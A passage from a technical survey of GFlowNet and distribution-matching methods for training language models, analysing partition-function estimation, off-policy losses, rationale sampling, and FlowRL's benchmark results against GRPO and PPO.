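Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that a learned network for Z(x) is not worth having in large-scale training. A run typically lasts a few hundred updates, which is too short for a new network to learn Z(x). When they replaced the network's output with random numbers of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned version. This is expected in theory for samples close to the current policy, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged, even if the baseline is random. The test shows that the network wasn't helping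 in that setup, but it is weaker evidence about training on old or external samples, where Z is more than a baseline.

Liu and colleagues also examined a published FlowRL training log, in which the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. With their own batch-average method, it stayed below 6.2, but that method also clips large residuals, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from removing the network.

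They also report that minimizing the variance directly barely improved on the untrained model, so they treat the batch average as a constant when they differentiate. In the plain form of the loss, this does not change the gradient, because the residuals around their own average sum to zero and the gradient through the average cancels. The performance gap they saw probably comes from other differences between the two training setups.

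### Samples from any source

When the policy matches the target, the residual is zero for every text, including texts the policy would rarely generate. Training can therefore use samples from any distribution that gives every text some probability, and the optimum is the same for all such distributions if the policy can represent the target. Hu and colleagues mix samples from the current policy, samples from the policy at a higher or lower temperature, and earlier texts kept in a replay buffer. DPG can use such texts too, but computing P/q requires each text's probability under the distribution it was sampled from.

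In practice, this lets the program reuse rare successes. For example, the narrow policy from the previous section gives C a probability of 0.01, while the target gives it 0.30. With the true log Z, C's residual is −3.39. On policy, C makes up one sample in a hundred, so its average push is 0.01 × 3.39 = 0.03. If a replay buffer contains the four answers in equal numbers, C's average push is 0.25 × 3.39 = 0.85, which is 25 times as large.

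Importance weights would undo this. To recover the on-policy gradient from the buffer, each C would need a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which brings its push back to 0.03. Zhu and colleagues apply such weights to answers from a slightly older policy because the link between trajectory balance and KL divergence requires on-policy samples. But the loss has the same minimum without the weights. Clipping keeps their weights close to 1, so they lose little by using them.

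The strongest evidence for off-policy training comes from a task that doesn't involve text. *GFlowNets and variational inference* trains models to sample possible causal networks for a given data set. The networks have at most five variables, which is few enough to list every network and compute the target distribution exactly. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's distribution and the target, so lower is better.

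| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods perform almost identically, and the importance-weighted version fails on the larger problems. There are only about 29,000 possible networks with five variables, so an exploratory sampler can reach a large share of them. But random exploration in text mostly produces nonsense, so useful off-policy samples have to come from other sources, such as human demonstrations or the model's own earlier successes.

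Off-policy training also has costs. The first concerns a policy that cannot represent the target. The samples then determine which errors count, and so which compromise is best. Here is the average squared residual of the narrow and broad policies, with log Z_θ at its true value:

| Policy | Samples from the base model | Samples from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Broad | 6.6 | 0.17 |

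Half of the base model's samples are A, which the broad policy produces far too often, so the narrow policy looks better. Samples from the target are mostly B and C, and the narrow policy has nearly lost C. Anyone who fills a replay buffer is therefore also choosing a measure of closeness, perhaps without realizing it. (Samples from the target do not turn the loss into the forward KL, either. They give the average of the squared log-ratio, which is a different quantity.)

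The second drawback is that errors in log Z no longer cancel. Suppose the policy already matches the target but log Z_θ is too high by 1, so every residual is +1. The average update is still zero with on-policy samples, but with samples from the base model, a step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.49 for A, +0.30 for B, +0.15 for C and +0.05 for D, which moves the policy away from the target. The batch average avoids this problem because at the target every text gives the correct estimate of log Z, wherever the text came from.

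A low loss on the training samples guarantees little about texts missing from those samples. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) bounds the sum of the forward and reverse KL in terms of the square root of the product of the average loss and a coverage ratio. The ratio is large if the training distribution seldom includes texts that matter for comparing the policy with the target. If the ratio rises from 1 to 100, the loss must be a hundred times smaller to give the same guarantee. Earlier bounds in *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) depend on the largest error for any possible text, and that paper describes them as often impractical for judging how close a trained model is to its target.

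Long texts make all this harder, because the residual contains a sum over every token. Zhu and colleagues found that answers of up to 8,000 tokens led to exploding gradients, so they divided the log-probabilities by the length of the answer. This stabilizes training but changes the target.

### Reverse KL under another name

For samples from the policy, trajectory balance and reverse KL have the same expected gradient up to a factor of 2:

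½·E over π_θ of ∇δ(y)² = E over π_θ of δ(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_θ‖p)

One differentiates the squared residual with the samples held fixed. The last step holds because δ equals log(π_θ/p) plus a constant, and the constant contributes nothing to the expected gradient. In f-DPG's terms, −δ is the reverse-KL pseudo-reward, log(p/π_θ), with a baseline. Both papers by Whitammer and colleagues prove the result, as does *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks* (2022). *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) extends it to more general spaces, including continuous ones. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) points out that a tree has no backward policy to learn, so the equivalence takes this simple form.

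On-policy trajectory balance therefore also favors the narrow policy when β is small and the network cannot represent the target. Reward maximization with a KL penalty of the same strength has the same target and, on policy, the same expected gradient as the method of Zhu and colleagues, which they present as a way to cover many good solutions where reward maximization finds one.

The balance equations for prefixes also have older counterparts. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes reward plus a multiple of the policy's entropy, so that the best policy is a spread-out distribution. If the reward for a finished text is log P(y) and the entropy has weight 1, the objective is log Z − KL(π_θ‖p), which is highest at the target. To see the connection for prefixes, write the flow as F(s) = π₀(s)·exp(V(s)/β). Detailed balance then becomes

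V(s) = V(s′) − β·log(π_θ(s′ | s)/π₀(s′ | s))

The value of a prefix, V(s), is the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from there. For the empty text it is β·log Z = 0.2 × 4.31 = 0.86, which is the tilted distribution's score on the penalized objective. Path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2017, trains a policy and a value function to satisfy this kind of equation over stretches of any length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that subtrajectory balance is equivalent to path consistency learning for text, and that others had already used path consistency learning for text generation.

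GFlowNet training is equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning (RL) even when an object can be built in several orders, provided the RL reward is corrected. Without the correction, entropy-regularized RL counts each order separately, so a molecule with two orders appears twice as often as it should. GFlowNet researchers at first concluded that the two approaches were equivalent only on trees, where each object has one construction order. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) extends the equivalence by adding the logarithm of the backward policy's probability to the reward at each step. If a molecule's two orders are equally likely under that policy, each path gets an additional log ½, which halves its probability and removes the double counting.

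With this correction, Tiapkin and colleagues show that detailed balance and trajectory balance correspond to existing reinforcement learning algorithms. They also report that standard entropy-regularized methods can match or beat GFlowNet training, contrary to some earlier experiments. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) extends the correction to rewards assigned to whole trajectories and finds that many established GFlowNet objectives are equivalent to known algorithms.

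These results also affect how to interpret the protein experiment, where trajectory balance scored 18.4 on diversity and two entropy-regularized baselines scored 7.3 and 8.4. Whitammer and colleagues tuned the entropy weight for at least one of the baselines, and that weight determines how varied the best policy is. The gap may therefore reflect differences in the target distributions as well as in the training methods.

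### What GFlowNets add for text

For left-to-right text, the main practical contribution of GFlowNets is a squared loss that works on texts from any source without importance weights. Path consistency learning already had this property, but policy-gradient methods such as GRPO need fresh samples or a correction for old ones. The target distribution and the on-policy gradient are not new. The loss is also easy to add to existing training code, since it uses only the log-probabilities of the policy and base model, the reward and some estimate of log Z.

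GFlowNets introduced the treatment of several construction orders, but it has no effect on ordinary text. It could matter for models that fill in words in any order, because many orders can produce the same text. It could also matter for reasoning, where many derivations can lead to the same answer. A left-to-right GFlowNet treats each derivation as a separate object. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has nine derivations and the other has one. If all ten derivations have the same score, the target gives the first answer 90% of the probability. A developer who wants the two answers in equal proportion has to write that into P.

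## Learning to sample hidden text from a posterior

Hu and colleagues designed their 2023 method for text that is easy to judge in context but hard to write from left to right. Given the beginning x and the end y of a text, a model should write the middle, h, with the probability that h has once the ending is known. This is a posterior distribution:

p(h | x, y) = π₀(h | x)·π₀(y | x, h) / Σ π₀(h′ | x)·π₀(y | x, h′)

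The numerator is the score P(h), the base model's probability of writing h after x times its probability of then writing y. One pass over the text gives both probabilities. The denominator is the partition function, the total probability of writing y after x with any hidden text in between, so it again sums over every possible text. The posterior is also a reward-tilted distribution, with β = 1 and the log-probability of y given x and h as the reward.

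Suppose the hidden text is a rationale, meaning reasoning written before an answer. A, B, C and D are now four rationales for a yes/no question. A is flawed and leaves the model guessing, while the other three are sound and usually lead to the right answer.

| Rationale | Probability after the question | Probability of the right answer | Score P | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.36 |
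| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

A model that answers after sampling from the posterior is right 76% of the time, up from 70%. But it still uses the flawed rationale 36% of the time, because A was common to begin with and a guess is often right.

### Stories, reasons and likelier sentences

Story infilling fits the formula directly. The sampler sees the beginning and the ending and writes what comes between them.

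In chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps (a rationale) before answering, x is the question and y is the answer. The sampler takes only x as input, because the answer to a new question is unknown. Training uses known answers to score the sampler's rationales. The formula therefore defines the right distribution for the training questions, and the sampler has to generalize to other questions.

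Tempered continuation has no fixed ending. The target is the power distribution π₀(h | x)^(1/T), where a temperature T below 1 favors likelier sentences. Lowering the temperature of each token separately gives a different result. Suppose the first token is L with probability 0.6, followed by one of six equally likely sentences, or R with probability 0.4, followed by a single sentence. At T = 0.5, the target squares the sentence probabilities, so it starts with L 27% of the time. Squaring the token probabilities instead produces L 69% of the time.

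### The training loop

The sampler starts as a copy of the language model, and a frozen copy provides the scores. Hu and colleagues train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small matrices added to the model's existing weights. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter has 80 million. Each update then works as follows:

1. Give the sampler x, and also y if it will be available in use.
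2. Collect hidden texts from the sampler, at various temperatures, and from the replay buffer.
3. Use the frozen model to score each text, including every shorter version that stops early.
4. Compute the subtrajectory balance loss and update the adapter.

In the classification experiment, a batch contained eight reviews with 64 rationales each. The buffer kept the highest-scoring rationales and dropped the others as better ones arrived.

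At first the sampler may produce nothing useful, so training starts with some rationales already in the buffer. For stories and arithmetic, these come from the data set. For classification, the base model writes them after seeing the correct label. The hidden texts were very short, at most 25 tokens for stories, 20 for arithmetic and 5 for classification.

### Alternating between the sampler and the answering model

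So far the model that answers has stayed frozen. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for models with hidden variables, improves it too. For any sampler q, the log-probability of the answer splits into two terms:

log π(y | x) = E over q of log(π(h, y | x)/q(h)) + KL(q‖π(h | x, y))

The E-step trains the sampler toward the posterior, which brings the KL divergence toward zero. The M-step draws rationales from the sampler and trains the answering model on the question, rationale and answer together, which raises the first term. If both steps are exact, the probability of the known answer cannot fall. This guarantee does not hold in practice because a learned sampler is approximate.

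EM can also entrench a bad rationale. With only one training question, an exact M-step makes the answering model write A 36% of the time and give the right answer after every rationale, including A. The next posterior is then identical to the current one, so A stays at 36%. If the M-step changed only how often the model writes each rationale, A would fall to 24% in the next round and keep falling. With many questions, the model can learn to give the right answer after an uninformative rationale only if it works out the answer from the question itself.

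### The 2023 experiments

In a first test, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for random integers between 0 and 100. Fine-tuning the model to match the uniform distribution reduced the KL divergence between its outputs and that distribution from 3.37 to 0.0000975. They plotted 512,000 draws, and a perfectly uniform generator would show about the same divergence by chance in a sample of that size. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reward-maximizing algorithm, taught the model to produce valid numbers but left their frequencies heavily skewed.

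For sentence continuation, the team used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 prompts from web pages. At low temperatures, the best of eight samples had a higher likelihood than the output of diverse beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and pushes them apart. With five times the compute, diverse beam search reached a similar likelihood, but its sentences were less varied. Every additional token lowers a text's likelihood, so high likelihood doesn't guarantee good writing. For example, one continuation of a text about a fundraising campaign was just "Please share."

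The infilling task used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing. Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the full training set of stories, because no pretrained model they tried assigned high probability to plausible stories. They then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the sampler's completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning, 2.4 for prompting and 4.3 for the original stories. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the original sentence, was 0.184 for the sampler and 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning.

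The classification task was to decide whether a text about a film is objective or subjective. GPT-J wrote ten rationales for each text, answered after each one, and took a majority vote. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| Learned sampler | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
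| Learned sampler, then one M-step | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| Learned sampler, buffer not seeded | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

The sampler helped most when labels were scarce, and supervised fine-tuning matched it with 50 labels. The M-step raised accuracy in two of the three cases and lowered it in the other. Without the seeded buffer, the sampler's advantage over supervised fine-tuning disappeared, so the initial rationales mattered as much as the objective.

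In the arithmetic task, GPT-J had to add and subtract several integers with a calculator that accepts only two at a time. It had to write an expression such as "9 + 4 =", let the calculator fill in 13, and continue. Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked examples to seed the buffer. The training questions contained three or four numbers, so test questions with five measured generalization.

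| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Learned sampler, 50 seed rationales | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Learned sampler, 10 seed rationales | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| Learned sampler, no seed rationales | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

This is the largest gain in the paper, but again it depends on the seeds. Without them, the sampler did worse than PPO at every length.

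All these models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks would be trivial for today's systems. The results mainly show that the training method can work when someone supplies good examples to start from.

### Reasoning in steps

*Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies GFlowNet training to whole reasoning steps. In BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking colored blocks, a step is a move and a state is an arrangement of the blocks. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same arrangement, so a state can have several parents. The backward policy assigns them equal probability. Training uses trajectory balance with a batch estimate of log Z.

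The target now depends on a reward instead of the probability of a fixed ending. A successful plan earns 100 points, plus λ times a bonus for each move that increases with the probability the model assigns to the move. The bonus is −1/log π(move), which is 9.5 for a move with probability 0.9 and 99.5 for one with probability 0.99. With a large λ, the bonuses for a few high-probability moves can therefore exceed the 100 points for success, which may be why Yu and colleagues found that setting λ too high reduced accuracy.

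Training also uses local search to find good plans. The search takes the best plan in a batch and replaces its later moves with random ones, which needs no language model. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on problems that need six moves, after training on 15 examples. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 40 attempts succeeds.

| Method | Problems solved | Different solutions per solved problem |
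|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7% | 1.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 24.6% | 1.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the method of Hu and colleagues | 40.7% | 1.05 |
| Flow of Reasoning | 78.4% | 1.33 |
| Without local search | 53.9% | 1.31 |
| Without bonuses for moves | 47.1% | 1.21 |
| Without either | 30.3% | 1.17 |

Without local search and the bonuses, the method solves fewer problems than Hu and colleagues' method. Working in steps is probably useful because it makes those two additions possible, which account for most of the gain. Even the full method has limited diversity, finding only 1.33 different solutions per solved problem in 40 attempts.

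The gains elsewhere were mostly smaller. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, accuracy rose from 29% with supervised fine-tuning to 48%, with solutions from a Python program added to the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.4%. Adding a second model that scored the intermediate steps raised it to 62.6%.

### Searching for a prompt

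The hidden text can also be a prompt. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for an instruction that makes a language model perform well on a task, given a few examples with answers. The posterior would be proportional to the instruction's probability under a reference model times the probability of all the correct answers given that instruction. But the probability of the answers predicted test accuracy poorly in all six classification tasks they checked, so they replaced it with the number of training examples answered correctly, plus a small constant.

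Under this target, an instruction that gets twice as many examples right scores about twice as high, but one extra token with probability 0.5 under the reference model cancels that gain. An exact sampler would therefore write mostly plausible instructions, with only a mild preference for accurate ones. But Cho and colleagues need only one good instruction, and they keep the best ones found during training. They also insert earlier instructions, including high-scoring ones, into the prompt given to the sampler and the reference model. This changes the target each time, so the method is more like a guided search than an attempt to match one distribution.

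Their ablation on ten text-generation tasks supports this interpretation. Average accuracy was 74.4% when they neither reused old samples for training nor updated the request. Reusing samples raised it to 75.2%, updating the request raised it to 78.0%, and doing both raised it to 80.2%.

The full method averaged 78.7% on six text classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best competing prompt optimizer. On 24 tasks that require the model to infer an instruction from examples, it scored 65.0% versus 57.7%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it reached 50.5% versus 46.9% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the standard deviations were 3.8 and 1.9 points.

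### Longer rationales

Scoring every possible stopping point takes a lot of compute when rationales are about 1,000 tokens long. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the score only at every eighth token and interpolates the scores in between. It trains Qwen2.5-VL models, which answer questions about images, on 3,000 examples. The trained 7-billion-parameter model improved on its base model by 6.6% and on GRPO by 10.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter model improved on its base by 13.9%.

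Unrestricted exploration made the sampler produce meaningless text, so Sun and colleagues discard any rationale that scores too far below a reference written by a stronger model such as GPT-4o. The required score rises during the first 50 updates. The filter removes nonsense to which the scoring model assigns low probability, but it doesn't remove nonsense that scores high.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, alternate between training a sampler that is given the answer as a hint and training a reasoning model that isn't. They train the sampler on the reasoning model's rationales, weighting each one by how often it leads to a correct answer, which approximates the forward KL. They then train the reasoning model on the sampler's rationales.

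Using a verifier to check answers avoids a weakness of Hu and colleagues' score. Many answers have several acceptable wordings, so the probability of one exact wording can be low even when the model nearly always answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy from sampled answers has a lower worst-case variance than using the probabilities of individual wordings, if accuracy is at least one divided by the number of acceptable wordings.

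The second half of the loop needs importance weights, because the rationales come from a sampler that is given the answer. These weights vary enormously for long rationales, so the method takes the nth root of each likelihood ratio, where n is the number of tokens. If a 2,000-token rationale is e²⁰ times less likely without the answer, its weight falls by only 1%. This keeps training stable, but hardly discourages reasoning that the model could not have produced without the answer. The paper reports consistent improvements over strong baselines with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on mathematics, code and science questions.

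Other recent work keeps the hidden-variable formulation but simplifies the sampling. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) uses EM to write new problems, with a rationale linking a list of concepts to each problem. It draws eight rationales, keeps the one with the highest joint probability, and fine-tunes on it. This pushes the sampler toward the most likely rationale and away from the full posterior. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) instead approximates the posterior by rejection sampling.

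Researchers have also used GFlowNets to sample things other than written rationales. *Perceptual Flow Network for Visually Grounded Reasoning* (2026) samples sequences of observations about an image, and *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) replaces the words of a rationale with vectors inside the network.

### Likely rationales and correct ones

Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution makes their method robust to errors in the score, whereas PPO exploits them. Their examples make this explanation doubtful. For the question "8 + 7 + 2 + 7", PPO learned to repeat the expression without calculating anything. This repetition has a log-score of −2.39, while the correct calculation has a log-score of −11.72. If these are the scores used in training, an exact sampler would produce the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the calculation. The arithmetic experiment also lowered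 the temperature of the score to 0.5, which squares this ratio to more than 100 million.

The sampler's 95% accuracy therefore cannot come from matching its target exactly. More likely, the seed rationales led it to correct calculations, and training did not change it enough for it to find the repetitions. This would also explain why accuracy collapsed without the seeds. Hu and colleagues recognize that the base model sometimes gives incorrect rationales high scores, and they tried to correct for this by placing three worked examples before the question when computing the score.

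For subjective film texts, the most common rationale, in 26% of samples, was that the review is "about a movie review". This gives no reason to call a text subjective, and the sampler also produced it for 7% of the objective texts. Accuracy was still 88%. The phrase seems to work as a code that makes the frozen model output "subjective", but a reader would learn little from it about what in the text justified the label.

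The rationale h may sometimes have no influence on the answer. If the model can answer correctly from the question alone, π₀(y | x, h) is nearly the same for every h and cancels from the posterior. The sampler then learns to write the same kinds of rationales as the base model, whether or not they are sound. A high probability for the right answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the stated reasoning.

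Another risk is that a model shown the answer can write a rationale that looks correct but has flawed reasoning, as *See, Think, Learn* (2025) warns. This applies to the seed rationales for the film texts and to the sampler of Zhou and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues measured the gap between right answers and right reasoning on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with one valid proof each. They rewarded only steps on the correct proof, not the final answer. The trained model still got 88.7% of the answers right but only 54.6% of the proofs. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which fine-tunes on rationales that reach the right answer, scored almost the same, with 88.9% and 54.0%. On problems unlike those in training, Yu and colleagues' method got 63.1% of answers and 28.9% of proofs right, compared with 50.1% and 24.6% for STaR.

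## Distribution matching for reasoning models

A reasoning model's chain of thought is often thousands of tokens long. The policy's output y includes both this reasoning and the final answer, though a verifier usually checks only the answer. The target is still the tilt from the four-answer example, but long outputs make it harder to train toward.

A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small differences add up. If the policy's log-probability differs from the base model's by 0.01 nats per token, the difference over 4,000 tokens is 40 nats, a probability ratio of about 10¹⁷. By comparison, the reward for a right answer contributes 1/β nats, which is 15 in FlowRL, the GFlowNet method that trains a network to predict log Z(x).

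The partition function also varies widely between questions. With 1/β = 15 and a yes/no reward, log Z(x) is 14.3 for a question that the base model gets right half the time, 10.4 for one it gets right one time in a hundred, and 1.5 for one it gets right one time in a million. Large training runs also have to use stale samples, because some machines generate answers while others update the policy. An answer therefore often comes from an older version of the policy than the one it trains.

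### FlowRL's loss

Zhu and colleagues modify trajectory balance to deal with these problems. The conference version of FlowRL, from ICLR 2026, minimizes

w · (log Z_θ(x) + (1/|y|)·log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)) − r̂(y)/β)²

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The weight w is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. The program clips w to keep it close to 1 and treats it as a constant when differentiating. The normalized reward r̂ is the answer's reward minus the average reward for a group of eight answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

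This normalization makes the target depend on the policy. If four of the eight answers are right, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are right, they all get 0, so the target becomes the base model's distribution, which still gives some probability to wrong answers.

The normalization also leaves the network for Z with little to learn. For a given group, the log Z that minimizes the squared loss is the average of r̂/β minus the average log-ratio per token. The normalized rewards always average zero and the log-ratios per token are small, so the best value is close to 0 for easy and hard questions alike. Liu and colleagues observed values averaging about 0.5 in FlowRL training, which helps explain why random replacements did not harm the 7-billion-parameter model.

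### What dividing by length does to the target

Length normalization keeps FlowRL's training stable. In an ablation without it, the gradient's size reached 4.6 million at step 10, when the average answer had 1,827 tokens. By step 50, answers had shrunk to nine tokens.

But it changes the target. Liu and colleagues show that a policy with zero loss on every text would satisfy

π_θ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(|y|·(r̂(y)/β − log Z_θ(x)))

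If all answers have the same length, this is an ordinary tilt with 1/β multiplied by that length. For answers of 2,000 tokens, FlowRL's 1/β of 15 becomes 30,000, which makes the tilt practically a filter for the highest-reward answers.

If the answers differ in length, the result is not the filter either. The right answers together have to gain probability, so the bracket in the exponent is slightly above zero for them. Multiplying the bracket by |y| boosts longer answers more. In the table, B has 1,000 tokens and C and D have 2,000. The last two columns show the target with length normalization when the base model is right 50% of the time and 1% of the time.

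| Answer | Tokens | Filter | Half right | One in a hundred right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| D | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because answers to the same question usually have similar lengths. When the lengths differ, however, it can be large on hard questions, as the last column shows.

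FlowRL probably never gets near this target. For a group with four right answers out of eight, zero loss would require a log Z of about 15, far above the typical 0.5. Length normalization has a more immediate effect on the updates. The narrow policy from earlier gives B a probability of 0.97 and C only 0.01. Compared with the base model, B has gained 1.2 nats and C has lost 2.7. Only this 3.9-nat difference in the loss reflects that B is too common relative to C. Dividing by 2,000 tokens shrinks the difference to 0.002, while the gap between right and wrong answers in r̂/β is at least 30. FlowRL's loss therefore does very little to stop the policy from favoring one right answer over the others.

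### FlowRL and GRPO side by side

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already matches a reward-tilted distribution, although Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a shift from reward maximization to distribution matching. Their appendix shows that FlowRL's objective, before length normalization, amounts to maximizing reward, entropy and the base model's log-probability together. They say they use reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy, not the target, but DPG minimizes forward KL under the same restriction.

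The formulas for FlowRL and GRPO are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Like FlowRL, GRPO uses the normalized reward r̂ and, in the form Zhu and colleagues give, divides by the length of the answer. At the first step the policy equals the base model, so the log-ratio is zero. If log Z_θ is also zero, FlowRL's update is GRPO's multiplied by 30. AdamW, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, largely cancels this constant factor because it rescales its steps.

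The base model's influence stays small later in training. If the log-probability of a 2,000-token answer has changed by 100 nats, the log-ratio term is 100/2,000 = 0.05, compared with reward terms of around 15.

This also makes a missing KL penalty an unlikely explanation for GRPO's lower scores. Zhu and colleagues include a penalty in their GRPO formula but don't report its weight, so they may have trained the baselines without one. But if FlowRL's pull toward the base model is this weak, it can hardly explain much of FlowRL's advantage.

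Clipping is a more likely cause. PPO and GRPO stop updating on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. FlowRL's clip only limits the weight w, so the answer continues to affect the policy. In Zhu and colleagues' ablation with the 7-billion-parameter model, removing w lowered average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%. This drop is almost three times FlowRL's lead over GRPO at that size, and it is surprisingly large for a factor that a typical clip would keep between 0.8 and 1.2.

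The value of log Z may also affect answer length. With length normalization, log Z_θ is no longer just a baseline, because the update contains log Z_θ times the average of (1/|y|)·∇log π_θ(y), which is the gradient of the average of 1/|y|. A positive log Z_θ therefore pushes the policy toward longer answers at first. This push is small compared with the reward's effect, except in groups where all the answers get the same reward. FlowRL's answers did grow faster than GRPO's, reaching about 2,000 tokens by step 100 compared with 1,200.

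The ablations of Z don't show whether this explains the gains. Removing Z lowered accuracy from 15.4% to 9.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.8% to 4.6% on the 2025 AIME, and replacing it with a constant lowered accuracy even more. But using a network with five layers instead of three lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing Z, to 10.5% and 6.8%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and if the network's depth can matter this much, some of these differences are probably noise between training runs.

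### Results on mathematics and code

Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps for every method. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over 16 answers per problem. The last two columns come from Liu and colleagues, who tested random values of log Z and their own method, GFlowRL.

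| Benchmark | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | FlowRL, random Z | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 24.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH-500 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 72.9 | 86.3 |
| Minerva | 27.0 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 43.0 |
| Olympiad | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 51.8 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
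| Average | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 44.7 | 50.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO are differences in percentage points between these averages. With the smaller model, FlowRL averages 35.6%, 3.2 points above GRPO and 3.7 above PPO.

Most of FlowRL's gain over GRPO comes from MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. On AMC 2023, FlowRL scores below both PPO and GRPO, and with the smaller model it trails GRPO by 10 points. Training on mathematics with GRPO lowered the larger model's score on Minerva, which is itself a mathematics benchmark. The settings or the answer format may have caused this drop, so part of FlowRL's lead may come from a weak baseline.

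Using random values of log Z instead of learned ones lowers the 32-billion-parameter model's average by 3.7 points but does not lower the smaller model's. With random values, FlowRL still beats GRPO by 6.4 points on the larger model, so the learned partition function could account for at most about a third of FlowRL's gain over GRPO. Its share may be smaller, because the random version wins on two of the six benchmarks and the difference between the two versions may be partly due to chance.

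For code, Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With FlowRL, the model reached a rating of 1,549 on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, compared with 1,403 with PPO and 1,314 with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL led PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy and 1.8 points in pass@16, and it led GRPO by 4.7 and 4.0 points. If these leads came from a wider range of solutions, one would expect them to grow with more attempts, but both shrank slightly.

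A reviewer on Graphcore's research blog notes that the FlowRL paper doesn't compare its method with newer reinforcement learning methods such as DAPO and ProRL, several of which also try to preserve diversity. The reviewer therefore sees no basis for concluding that GFlowNets work better than reward maximization, and calls for replications with better benchmarks.

### Measuring the variety of solutions

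To measure diversity, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of 16 attempts at each AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5. FlowRL scored 2.28, PPO 1.31, GRPO 1.23 and REINFORCE++ 1.11. Human raters, using a scale from 1 to 3, ranked the methods in the same order, with 2.45 for FlowRL and 1.67 for PPO.

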